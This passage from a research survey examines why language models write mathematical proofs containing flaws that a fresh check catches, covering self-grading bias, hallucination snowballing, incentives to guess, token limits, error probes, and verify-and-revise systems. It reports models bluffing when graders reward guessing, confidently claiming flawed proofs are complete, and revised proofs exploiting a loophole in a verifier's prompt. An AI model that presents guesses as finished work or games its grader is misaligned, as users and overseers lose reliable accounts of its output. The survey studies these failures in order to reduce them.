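Even in a fresh context, a proof keeps the style and ideas of the model that wrote it, so the same model might judge it too generously. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tests for this preference in university-level mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems, and 48 expert evaluators spent more than 1,000 hours grading them. Seven models then graded the same proofs on a scale from 0 to 1.

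The researchers adjusted for the experts' judgment of each proof's quality and for how strict each model was in general. The effect of a proof coming from the judge's own model family was then negligible, ranging from −0.014 to +0.033.

This seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' earlier finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro overscored its own proofs by 1.42 points out of 7. That is about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or six times the largest family effect here. One possible reason is that most of the comparisons in Gonzalez and colleagues involve related models, such as GPT-5.2 Pro judging GPT-5 Pro, and a model might favour its own proofs without favouring a related model's. The Gemini judge was also a newer version, Gemini 3.0 Pro.

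There is less conflict with the finding by Dekoninck and colleagues that three of four models were least accurate when judging their own proofs. A model can judge its own proofs inaccurately without favouring them on average, if it wrongly rejects as many as it wrongly accepts.

The judges were often too lenient, no matter who wrote the proof. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. If a model accepts its own flawed proof in a fresh context, that may simply be because it accepts many flawed proofs.

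## Why a model may write a step it would reject on review

When a fresh check finds the flaw, the writing run either lacked something the checking run had or had something in its context that interfered. The four main possible explanations are that the model had already made a claim that needed the false step, that its own trace made the step look better supported than it was, that its training rewarded guessing, or that it ran out of tokens. What would have prevented the flaw, and therefore whether the model could have avoided it, depends on which explanation applies.

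### Commitment to an earlier claim

A model cannot delete what it has written, so one false claim can lead to others that support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, called this hallucination snowballing, a hallucination being a plausible falsehood. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4, the leading chat models of the time, three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

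- whether a number is prime (every number was)
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had)
- whether a list of 12 one-way flights connects one city to another (it never did).

Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before any reasoning. One token leaves room for very little computation. Showing by trial division that 9677 is prime requires ruling out all 25 primes below its square root, about 98.4. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the equation 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and the last digits alone show that the equation is wrong, because 3 × 5 ends in 5. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677.

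Zhang and colleagues think the first word causes the false equation. Once "No" is in the context, the natural continuation is a factorisation, which is false if the number is prime.

ChatGPT answered 60% of the questions wrongly, and GPT-4 answered 83% wrongly. In new sessions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of the false claims it had made to support its wrong answers, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. This was easier than checking a whole proof, because the researchers picked out each claim and asked about it alone. They included no true claims, so we cannot tell how often the models would have wrongly rejected true ones.

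Adding "Let's think step by step" to each question lowered ChatGPT's error rate to 9.4% and GPT-4's to 3.9%. The phrase gives no hint about a particular flaw, so the models could have avoided most of the original errors with a reasonable prompt. Running the original prompt with more randomness would not have been enough, because GPT-4 still answered 82% of the questions wrongly at a temperature of 0.9.

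Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, but they can still commit to a conclusion too early in the trace, and some prompts commit them from the start. A request to prove the twin prime conjecture implies that a proof exists, and a model that accepts this may write "both are prime" because the proof needs that claim. If commitment produces such a step, the step should become rarer when the user asks whether the statement is true or allows the answer "unresolved". The flaw would then be avoidable with a prompt that delays the commitment.

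The evidence from newer models is mixed. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied long factual answers by open models with their reasoning mode switched off. A claim that followed an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported itself in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), and 1.71 times as likely in the model with 8 billion parameters.

An unsupported claim multiplies the risk that the next claim will be unsupported by a larger ratio in bigger models, partly because they make fewer errors after supported claims. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but the 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the smallest model in both situations. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 29% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model and 74% of the time in the smallest. Multiplying these rates by the ratios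 gives about 50% and 80% after an unsupported claim. A first error thus raised the larger model's risk by about 21 percentage points, compared with 6 for the smallest.

Chakrabarti also found that a model's uncertainty about the next token jumps at the first false claim and then halves within one token. After that, there is little sign of doubt about the claim in the model's probabilities, which may be why the model builds on it in later text.

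*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar effect in multi-turn tasks. Models made more errors when their earlier turns contained errors, and larger models were no less affected. But Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Errors in earlier turns therefore explain little about the failures of reasoning models, although an error within the reasoning trace might still lead to more errors.

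There is also a mathematical theory of the self-correction blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state. They multiply together the matrices that describe how each step passes the disturbance on to the next. The spectral radius of the product, ρ, indicates whether a disturbance grows or dies out when the process repeats. Their first claim is that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ ≥ 1. Their second is that a word such as "Wait" restores correction when its relative effect on the internal state is greater than

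κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

These two claims conflict. When ρ ≥ 1, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word with an effect would restore correction. To explain why "Wait" works, Petrova and Vejsiu set ρ to 0.95, but their first claim implies that there is no blind spot to remove at that value. They also treat a user's error as input text and the model's own error as an internal disturbance, but a token the model writes also becomes input text for the next step. The theory therefore gives little support to the idea that early errors grow until the model cannot correct them.

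### The trace as false support

Aletheia, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical research, writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain why it separates checking from writing. When they separated a model's final output from its thinking tokens and added suitable prompts, the model identified flaws it had overlooked while writing. They offer two hypotheses without choosing between them. A long thinking trace may lend misleading support to a wrong solution, or training may encourage the model to guess or bluff.

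On the first hypothesis, the trace makes the flawed proof more probable than it would otherwise be. If q is the problem, r the trace and y the flawed proof, then

p(y | q, r) > p(y | q),

and a verdict on y that the model reaches with r still in its context may be too favourable for the same reason. Suppose that, in the twin prime example, the trace tests the products 6 and 30, finds twin primes both times, and declares that the pattern holds. A checker that reads the trace sees two confirmations. A checker that reads only the proof has to choose its own tests, and may get as far as 210.

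Some evidence shows that wrong text in the context has this kind of influence. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice science questions in conversations that already contained wrong answers from the user or the model. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of these answers. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer in the context, even when it was wrong.

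*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) comes closer to comparing writing with checking. When asked to judge irrelevant thoughts, large models almost always identified them as unhelpful. When the researchers inserted the same thoughts into the models' own traces, the models often failed to recover and answer the original question. In 29 of 30 failures the researchers examined, the model reconsidered at least once, but it re-examined only its current line of reasoning and did not notice that it was solving an irrelevant question.

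However, the inserted thoughts came from outside the model, which may treat its own reasoning differently. Khullar and colleagues' experiments with code also count against the hypothesis, because GPT-5 still rated its own patches too generously when the reasoning behind them was removed.

One could test the hypothesis on proofs by asking the model for a verdict with and without the trace, keeping the question and the token budget the same. If the trace misleads the model, removing it should make the model reject more of the flawed proofs without rejecting more of the sound ones.

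In a single run, the model always has its own trace in context. If the trace causes the flaw, the model might be unable to avoid the flaw in one answer even with more tokens, but a workflow that passes only the draft to a new context could easily avoid it.

### Rewards for guessing

The bluffing hypothesis fits an argument by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare language models to students who bluff in written exams, which means giving plausible answers in which they have little confidence. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability p earns p points on average, so it never scores worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average becomes

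p − (1 − p)L,

and guessing pays only when p > L / (1 + L). A penalty of one point makes it worthwhile to guess above 50% confidence, and a penalty of three points above 75%.

The follow-up study in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), found that the vast majority of popular tests give no credit for abstaining. It also tested a self-check on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who selected models by accuracy alone would reject the procedure.

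With proofs, the incentive can be even stronger because graders miss flaws. Suppose a developer trains a model with a grader that accepts a flawed proof with probability m and always accepts a sound one. Presenting a proof then earns

p + (1 − p)m

on average, while abstaining earns nothing. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the proofs that experts failed in Gonzalez and colleagues' study. With such a grader, a model that could never solve the problem would still earn 0.38 points per attempt. Training would also favour flaws that the grader tends to overlook, which might help to explain why some proofs are meticulous in the routine parts and vague at the hardest step.

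These incentives explain why a model might tend to present a proof when it should abstain. They do not show that it had any doubt about a particular proof. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some errors arise before a model has learned to take tests at all. Let err be the probability that a model writes an invalid text after pre-training, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Let err_iiv be its error rate at telling valid texts from invalid ones, where it counts a text as valid if it gives the text a high enough probability. Then

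err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to invalid texts and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. When the last two terms are small, a model that cannot tell valid texts from invalid ones must write invalid ones, whatever its incentives. The inequality gives no guarantee in the other direction. If err_iiv is zero, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the model's rate of writing errors could still be anything.

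A successful self-check does not show whether the model was bluffing or overlooked the flaw. Two runs could produce exactly the same proof, even if the trace of one contains the remark "I have not dealt with n = 2" and the trace of the other never mentions that case. The fresh context would be identical for both, so the checker would be equally likely to reject the proof.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. So a model that bluffed could have abstained, but it might not have been able to find a correct proof. The argument doesn't cover a model that overlooked a flaw and was not uncertain.

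If the model was bluffing, telling it that a flawed proof scores worse than no proof should make it abstain instead of presenting flawed proofs, without affecting its sound ones. If it had overlooked the flaw, the warning should matter much less, unless it prompts a more careful search. In the Lemmata test, Gemini 2.5 Pro presented six flawed olympiad proofs as complete even though the prompt told it to admit failure, and it rejected four of them in fresh sessions. Oversight plausibly explains those four, but the model's habit of guessing may instead have been too strong for the instruction to overcome.

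### Running out of tokens

The simplest explanation is that the model did not have enough tokens to check its work. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems from that year's IMO. The model could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per query, and they observed that it almost always used them all on its first attempt. They note that even a trivial fact can take a few thousand tokens to prove.

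Suppose a proof has ten steps and checking each one takes 3,000 tokens. A fresh check needs 30,000 tokens, which fits within the 32,768-token limit. If the model did the same check in the run where it writes the proof, it would have only 2,768 tokens left to find the proof.

The checker starts with a new budget of 32,768 tokens, which casts doubt on the second premise of the self-check argument, that the checking run had no resources the writing run lacked. If the checker finds the flaw, that shows the model can do so with about twice as many tokens, but not that it could have avoided the error within the original limit.

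In the second step, Huang and Yang asked the model to review and improve its solution with a new token budget, and they consistently saw noticeable improvement. However, they give no figures for this step, and the model received an instruction to review as well as more tokens. Their first prompt had already told the model to check its solution and not to guess, yet the first attempts they sampled were of low quality. The model may have had no tokens left to follow these instructions, or the problems may have been too hard for it.

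If a lack of tokens caused the flaw, raising the limit should make such flaws rarer with the same prompt. Anyone who can raise the limit could then avoid the error. If the run stopped well short of its limit, the flaw needs another explanation.

Models sometimes stop reasoning too early. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra text in the context shortened models' reasoning and made them less likely to check their work. The researchers took traces that two models had produced on olympiad problems in a long context and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." Both models improved, and they improved more when the researchers first removed the extra text but kept the same traces. A fresh context may therefore help partly because it is short, and not only because it omits the trace.

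### Whether the writing run registered the error

If a model was bluffing, its internal activity as it wrote should contain some sign of doubt. Researchers look for such signs with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes at each token).

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, began by training a small Qwen model on a very narrow task, the game CountDown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the model can make 28 from 20, 14 and 40 as 40 × 14 / 20. It tries one combination after another and writes "this works" or "not 28" after each.

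Just before this verdict, a probe could distinguish successful attempts from failed ones with more than 90% accuracy in most of the model's layers. By adding the probe's "success" direction to the hidden states, the researchers could make the model declare success after a failed attempt. They could also disable the check by switching off as few as three of the model's 576 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens.

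In this game, the model computes whether an attempt has succeeded and uses the result. But the prompt contains the target, so checking only requires comparing two numbers. A proof has no target to compare each step with.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general signal in ordinary mathematics problems. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B separated traces with wrong final answers from those with correct ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence barely differed, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. In a smaller sample, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 after only the first step.

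A signal that appears before the model has made an error cannot be recognition of that error, although Yuan and colleagues interpret it as awareness of errors that the model conceals. The signal may only show that the problem is hard. To test this, they compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In several ordinary models, the probe still gave the wrong attempts higher error scores. In the one reasoning model they tested, it did not, although only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts.

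They then tried to use the signal to improve the models' answers, with little success:

- Shifting the hidden states away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most four percentage points.
- Using the probe to choose among 12 answers gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, compared with 75% for a majority vote.
- Asking the model to revise only the answers that were actually wrong raised accuracy by one point.
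- Replacing hidden states with those from a correct trace reduced accuracy or left it unchanged.

The researchers conclude that the signal can reveal errors in the reasoning but cannot correct them. None of these tests measured whether a model could use the signal to abstain, which requires only detecting that an answer is probably wrong. The probe detected wrong answers well, but it was trained on answers the researchers had already marked, and a model may be unable to use the same information without further training.

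*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), a more demanding study, found a weaker signal in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in reasoning mode. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, but a classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Most of what the probe detected could therefore also have been visible in the text.

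They also separated errors according to whether the model could have recovered. From selected points in each wrong trace, the researchers had the model write several new continuations and counted how many reached the correct answer. They treated a point as recoverable if the success rate there or at any later point they tested was above 10%. This gave three kinds of failure:

- Capability gap: the model could not recover even from the start, with only the problem in front of it.
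- Near miss: the trace remained recoverable throughout but still ended in a wrong answer.
- Loss at one step: the trace was recoverable until a particular step, such as a sign error, and not afterwards.

Capability gaps accounted for more than half of the wrong traces in both models. Trying those problems again would rarely have helped. These gaps are not quite capability limits in the sense used here, because the researchers did not try other prompts or larger budgets.

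The probe was worst at detecting capability gaps and traces lost at one step, which most resemble a proof with a single avoidable flaw. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave 81% of these traces at least a 50% chance of being correct, compared with 47% of near misses. A probe trained differently reversed the order, so the hidden states may contain information that the first probe did not use.

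Finding the step was harder still. At both model sizes, no single probe located it more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the trace to predict a late step. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained specifically to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs.

Lee and colleagues judged each attempt by whether it reached the target, and the other two studies relied on final answers. A proof, however, can reach a true conclusion through a false step. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) examines intermediate answers within a trace, but it also labels them by whether they match the problem's correct answer. The probes are therefore some evidence that a model could learn to withhold doubtful answers, but little evidence that it detects a particular false step while writing it.

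## Provers that check their own proofs

Several systems put into practice the third premise of the self-check argument, that a model could have used while writing what it can recognise when checking. In a refinement loop, the model writes a proof, checks it, uses what it found to revise the proof, and repeats. If the loop gets correct proofs from a model without changes to its weights, the model could already produce them with that procedure and budget. If developers have also trained the model to check proofs, that training may have created the ability.

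### The Huang–Yang loop

Huang and Yang designed a loop for the 2025 IMO and ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. It has six steps:

1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions treat a right answer with flawed reasoning as a failure, and ask for partial results if the model cannot find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews and improves the solution with a new token budget.
3. Under a different prompt, the model acts as a verifier. It goes through the solution step by step and lists the problems it finds.
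4. Optionally, the model reviews this list and deletes mistaken objections.
5. The model revises the solution in light of the list and returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a solution that passes verification five times, and rejects one that still has serious problems after repeated revision.

The verifier has to separate critical errors, such as a false inference or a wrong calculation, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. It skips later steps that depend on a critical error, but after a gap it assumes the conclusion holds and continues. It must not repair anything. These instructions could be used for any proof, so they contain no hint about where a particular flaw is.

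With the loop, each of the three models solved five of the six problems. For comparison, the evaluation project MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and choose the most promising one for human judges to grade. GPT-5 scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%. MathArena also ran the loop with Gemini on a 2025 competition for university students. Gemini scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% on its own.

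The 32-solution baseline already includes some self-checking, since each model chose among its own solutions. The loop adds revision, but also a great deal of computation. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run takes around 20 rounds and a hard problem may need up to 100 runs, which could mean thousands of calls to the model.

Huang and Yang conclude that the models had "latent capabilities" that the loop turned into rigorous proofs. This fairly describes what a model can do inside the loop, because its weights did not change. But it does not imply that any of the three models could have written a correct proof in a single answer, even with the combined budget of the original attempt and one self-check.

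### When a loop settles on a wrong proof

The same loop did much worse on the 30 harder problems of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems. Experts gave it a score of 24% when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dang and colleagues report that its verifier gave solutions to 28 of the 30 problems a perfect score in five separate calls. Most of those solutions were completely wrong.

Five checks offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose a verifier catches a flawed proof half the time and its verdicts are independent. A flawed proof then passes all five checks with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But a loop that keeps revising submits one proof after another. If the model never finds a sound proof, the chance that at least one flawed proof passes within 20 rounds is

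1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)²⁰ ≈ 47%.

The verdicts are probably not independent either, and revision makes the problem worse because each round removes the faults the verifier can detect and leaves the rest. Dang and colleagues call the result a cognitive well, in which the loop converges on a wrong proof that both the writer and the checker treat as basically correct. They also found that the solutions exploited a loophole in the verifier's prompt. Huang and Yang had observed that their verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they had no figures, and this may be truer of early drafts than of proofs revised many times.

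To get out of the well, Dang and colleagues have the model pick out the claims on which a stalled proof depends. The model then tries to prove each claim in a new conversation that doesn't include the surrounding proof, and tries to prove its negation in another. In the twin prime example, the claim would be that the numbers on either side of a product of the first few primes are always both prime. Proving the negation takes only one counterexample, such as 209. If the model finds it, the next round of writing starts with the information that the claim is false.

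This procedure uses unchanged models and gives them no hint about the flaw. On the same 30 problems, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 23.8% for a single call to 85.7%, and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2's from 15.2% to 66.7%. An automatic grader with reference solutions assigned these scores. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the procedure scored 87.6% and cost about nine dollars a problem.

On 30 easier problems, their prompt for writing solutions averaged 5.10 points out of 7, and Huang and Yang's averaged 4.92. A better first prompt therefore explains little of the gain, most of which came from testing claims and revising after the first attempt.

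### Systems that decline to answer

If a prover rejects all of its own attempts, it can report that it has no proof instead of presenting a flawed one. Google DeepMind's Aletheia often does this. Its generator, verifier and reviser each make several calls to a Gemini model, and they work in turn until the verifier approves a solution or they reach a preset limit on attempts.

Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia scored 93% on the 30 harder problems of IMO-ProofBench without tools. It returned solutions to 29 of them and scored 96% on those. On FutureMath Basic, an internal set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems and got more than 82% of those right, so it gave wrong solutions to fewer than 11% of the exercises.

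On both sets, Aletheia did better overall than Gemini Deep Think, which used the same base model without the separate verifier. Aletheia therefore evidently didn't achieve its low error rate by withholding most of its sound solutions along with the flawed ones. Deep Think remained behind even when it used more computation, so more computation alone doesn't explain Aletheia's results, although Feng and colleagues could not control Aletheia's computation precisely. At least with a separate check of its drafts, a system could abstain on these problems without losing too many sound solutions.

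### Separating the author from the referee

In early versions of the system described in *QED*, separate calls to one model were not enough to catch subtle flaws. The later version still allows one model to write and check, but it divides the check into stages:

- The first stage compares the theorem in the proof word by word with the original problem, since models sometimes prove an easier statement. It also looks up every citation and confirms that the proof deals with every subgoal.
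- The second stage goes through the argument step by step, and runs only if the proof has passed the first.

The prover must also mark each difficult original step and write it out in full detail. The verifier flags vague words such as "clearly" inside a marked step, as well as difficult steps the prover left unmarked.

With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, the system wrote 214 candidate proofs for 18 research projects. The verifier accepted 17, and specialists later accepted all 17. That is a good record for a model checking its own work, but with only 17 accepted proofs, the true share of flawed proofs among those it accepts could be as high as 16% (the 95% upper confidence limit). The results also do not show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

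For two of the problems that the system solved, the researchers also asked GPT-5.5 Pro directly for a proof, five times each. All ten attempts left out essential steps. Both problems require a lower bound and a matching upper bound. The researchers then tested the system with parts removed. Without the rule about marking difficult steps, the prover worked out the easier lower bound and only sketched the upper bound.

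The rule does not name any step, so a user could have given it in advance. This is some evidence that a model can avoid skipping the hard part when its instructions require it. But both problems also required a separate agent to plan the proof, because the prover otherwise kept abandoning its strategy. With only two problems, these comparisons illustrate the possible causes but do not measure them.

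Rethlas, a system from a group led by researchers at Peking University, divides the work more simply. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a generation agent and a verification agent, both using GPT-5.4, that work in a loop until the verifier passes a proof. Rethlas solved a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. A second system, Archon, translated the proof into Lean, which confirmed the result. Archon had to fill some nontrivial gaps in the prose proof and its references, so the verifier had passed a proof that was correct in substance but incomplete.

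*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) explains that the generator in Rethlas keeps its context from round to round, so dead ends and partial results remain available to it. The verifier starts afresh each time and receives only the proof and its references. This design is based on the assumption that the trace helps with writing a proof but harms checking it. That assumption fits one of the Aletheia paper's two hypotheses about why separate checks help, but no experiment with Rethlas isolates the trace's effect.

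GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its web interface, gave a wrong proof for a question about algebraic groups. Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, found a correct proof in 44 minutes, but it cited a theorem in a survey that did not contain the assertion it needed. The full statement was in a copyrighted book that the agent avoided quoting. On a harder problem about matroids, Rethlas produced three drafts, and its verifier rejected all of them. Danus, a larger system, solved that problem with GPT-5.5 by running seven agents for about five days. The agents established 3,157 intermediate facts, and the final proof needed 499 of them. Each fact had to pass a fresh verifier before other agents could rely on it.

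### Checking one objection at a time

If a model fails to find a flaw in its proof, a different kind of check may still find it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) divides checking into two tasks. A proposer searches the proof for possible errors, and a validator then decides whether each one is real and serious. The validator's task is narrower because the proposer has already identified where to look. In the Putnam proof, a proposer might suggest that the parity argument fails for some small n, and the validator would only have to test that suggestion.

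Liu, who helped to develop Rethlas, reports results for this method, OSVerify, with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The figures are hit rates for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%:

| Method | Putnam solutions | Olympiad-level solutions (Hard2Verify) | Research-level solutions (First Proof) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote over 16 checks | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
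| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means that the false-alarm limit could be met only by accepting every solution. The first three rows use the same unchanged model, so the model was much better at recognising flaws than a single check showed. Training the validator helped a lot on the Putnam solutions but made little difference on the other two sets.

Stronger models can also miss errors in ordinary checks. Liu and two colleagues wrote an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a 55-year-old problem in number theory. Twelve rounds of checking by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested a fix. Liu chose this case to illustrate the method, so it does not show how often OSVerify finds errors that ordinary checks miss.

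### What a loop adds to a single answer

How much a loop helps depends on the model inside it. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares one loop with model providers' own coding agents on the six problems of the 2026 IMO. The loop raised GLM 5.2's score from 20.7 to 32.0 points out of 42 and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 2.0 points. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem either way. The other models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs, with or without the loop. A loop can turn an occasional insight into a finished proof, but here it did not supply an insight that the models lacked.

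*QED-Nano* (2026) reports that a small model trained to write proofs improved from 40.0% to 56.9% on IMO-ProofBench with a procedure that summarises several parallel attempts. This gain need not come from checking, since combining ideas from different attempts can improve a proof even if no attempt contains an explicit verdict on another.

A program that calls a model in a loop can also solve problems that no single short answer from the same model can. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves this for a simple case. Suppose that, given a map of one-way roads, a model can only check whether a road leads directly from one town to another. A program can use the model to find out whether there is a route from A to B by finding the towns that A leads to, then the towns that those lead to, and so on, while keeping a list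 of the towns it has reached.

Deciding in one pass whether a route exists is much harder for a language model with a fixed number of layers than answering a question about a single road. Gai and colleagues show that no such model can do it on every map if NL ⊄ TC⁰, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. NL is a class of problems that includes finding routes, and TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. A chain of reasoning does not help if its length grows only with the logarithm of the map's size.

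They then tested the idea on competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B. The model reached 43.6% accuracy in a loop of 85 calls that combined solutions in a tree. When they trained the same model on transcripts of the loop to do the same work in one answer, its accuracy levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap, as did a longer chain of reasoning in a separate arithmetic task.

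The theorem implies that a model may be able to handle every call in the loop and still be unable to carry out the whole procedure in the space it has. A successful loop is therefore weak evidence about what the model could do in a single answer. The theorem does not rule out that a reasoning model with a very long trace could do everything the loop does.

### Training a prover to assess itself

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its prover, DeepSeekMath-V2, to check its own proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) begin *DeepSeekMath-V2* by observing that rewarding correct final answers does not teach a model to write valid proofs or recognise invalid ones. Models trained that way often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

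They first trained a verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample. A score of 1 means that the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 that it is sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 that it has a fatal flaw. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives its own score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

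R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

as long as its output has the right format.

Under this reward, a verifier that scores a flawed proof 0 earns full marks even if the errors it lists do not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore used expert ratings of the verifier's analyses to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed errors are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, R_meta, so that a correct score based on invented errors would earn little.

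The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave these ratings, and training had rewarded the verifier for earning high ones, so some of the rise may reflect the meta-verifier's preferences. Still, the result confirms that a verifier can learn to score proofs accurately without learning to justify its scores correctly.

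Shao and colleagues next trained a generator to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward. They met a problem similar to the one in the worked example. When they prompted the generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to rate the proof as correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could improve a proof when given the verifier's criticism, but it did not assess its own proofs as rigorously as the verifier did.

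The verifier and the generator had different weights, so this is not quite a self-check, but the developers started the generator's training from the verifier's weights. If the generator in this observation had the same origin, it started with the ability to find flaws, then either lost it while learning to write proofs or failed to apply it to its own work. Having the generator check its proof in a fresh context would have shown which happened.

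Shao and colleagues responded by changing the reward. The generator now has to write a proof Y followed by an assessment Z, in which it lists the problems with the proof and scores it. If both have the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z,

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is R_score × R_meta for the assessment, so it is high only if the generator's score is close to the verifier's and its explanation is good. Assuming that the meta-verifier fully approves of the explanation, the rewards are:

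| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Suppose the generator has written a proof that is sound with probability p and otherwise worthless. Calling it sound earns p on average, and calling it worthless earns 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p), so calling it sound is better only if p is greater than one half. Admitting failure earns 0.24, whereas it would earn nothing under an ordinary grader. A correct proof earns about four times as much, so the generator still has a strong reason to look for one. Its best strategy is to find and repair flaws before finishing the answer.

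As the generator improved, its remaining errors became harder for the verifier to find, and experts would have needed more and more time to label new proofs. Shao and colleagues automated this work as follows:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. When an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier judges several times whether the problem is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof receives that score. If no reported problem survives, it receives a 1.
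4. The developers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

Like OSVerify, the procedure relies on the fact that confirming a reported problem is easier than finding one. It replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training.

The finished model writes and checks its own proofs. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs, analyses each one 64 times, and revises the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks. It solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. On the 2024 Putnam, which included the problem with the missing case n = 2, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The Putnam solutions had been public for almost a year, so the IMO result is the cleaner test.

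Its self-assessments also became informative. For each of 31 problems that countries had proposed for the 2024 IMO, the model produced 32 proofs. The separate verifier scored the proofs that the model rated highest much better than average. On competition problems it could not fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs, so it could have withheld them. Before training, its habit of claiming success had prevented this.

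Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier with a reward for matching the experts' account of an error. Their procedure accepts a proof only if all eight separate checks accept it. It reached an F1 score of 82.1 on university-level proofs, well above GPT-5.5's score at its highest effort. So the method is not specific to DeepSeek's model or to olympiad problems.

### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

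DeepSeekMath-V2 needed experts to start the process. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, replaced them with reference solutions. Their method uses two copies of one model. The teacher sees the problem x, an attempt y and a reference solution y\*, while the student sees only x and y. Both produce a verdict v and written feedback f. Training brings the student's probabilities,

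p(v, f | x, y),

closer to the teacher's,

p(v, f | x, y, y\*).

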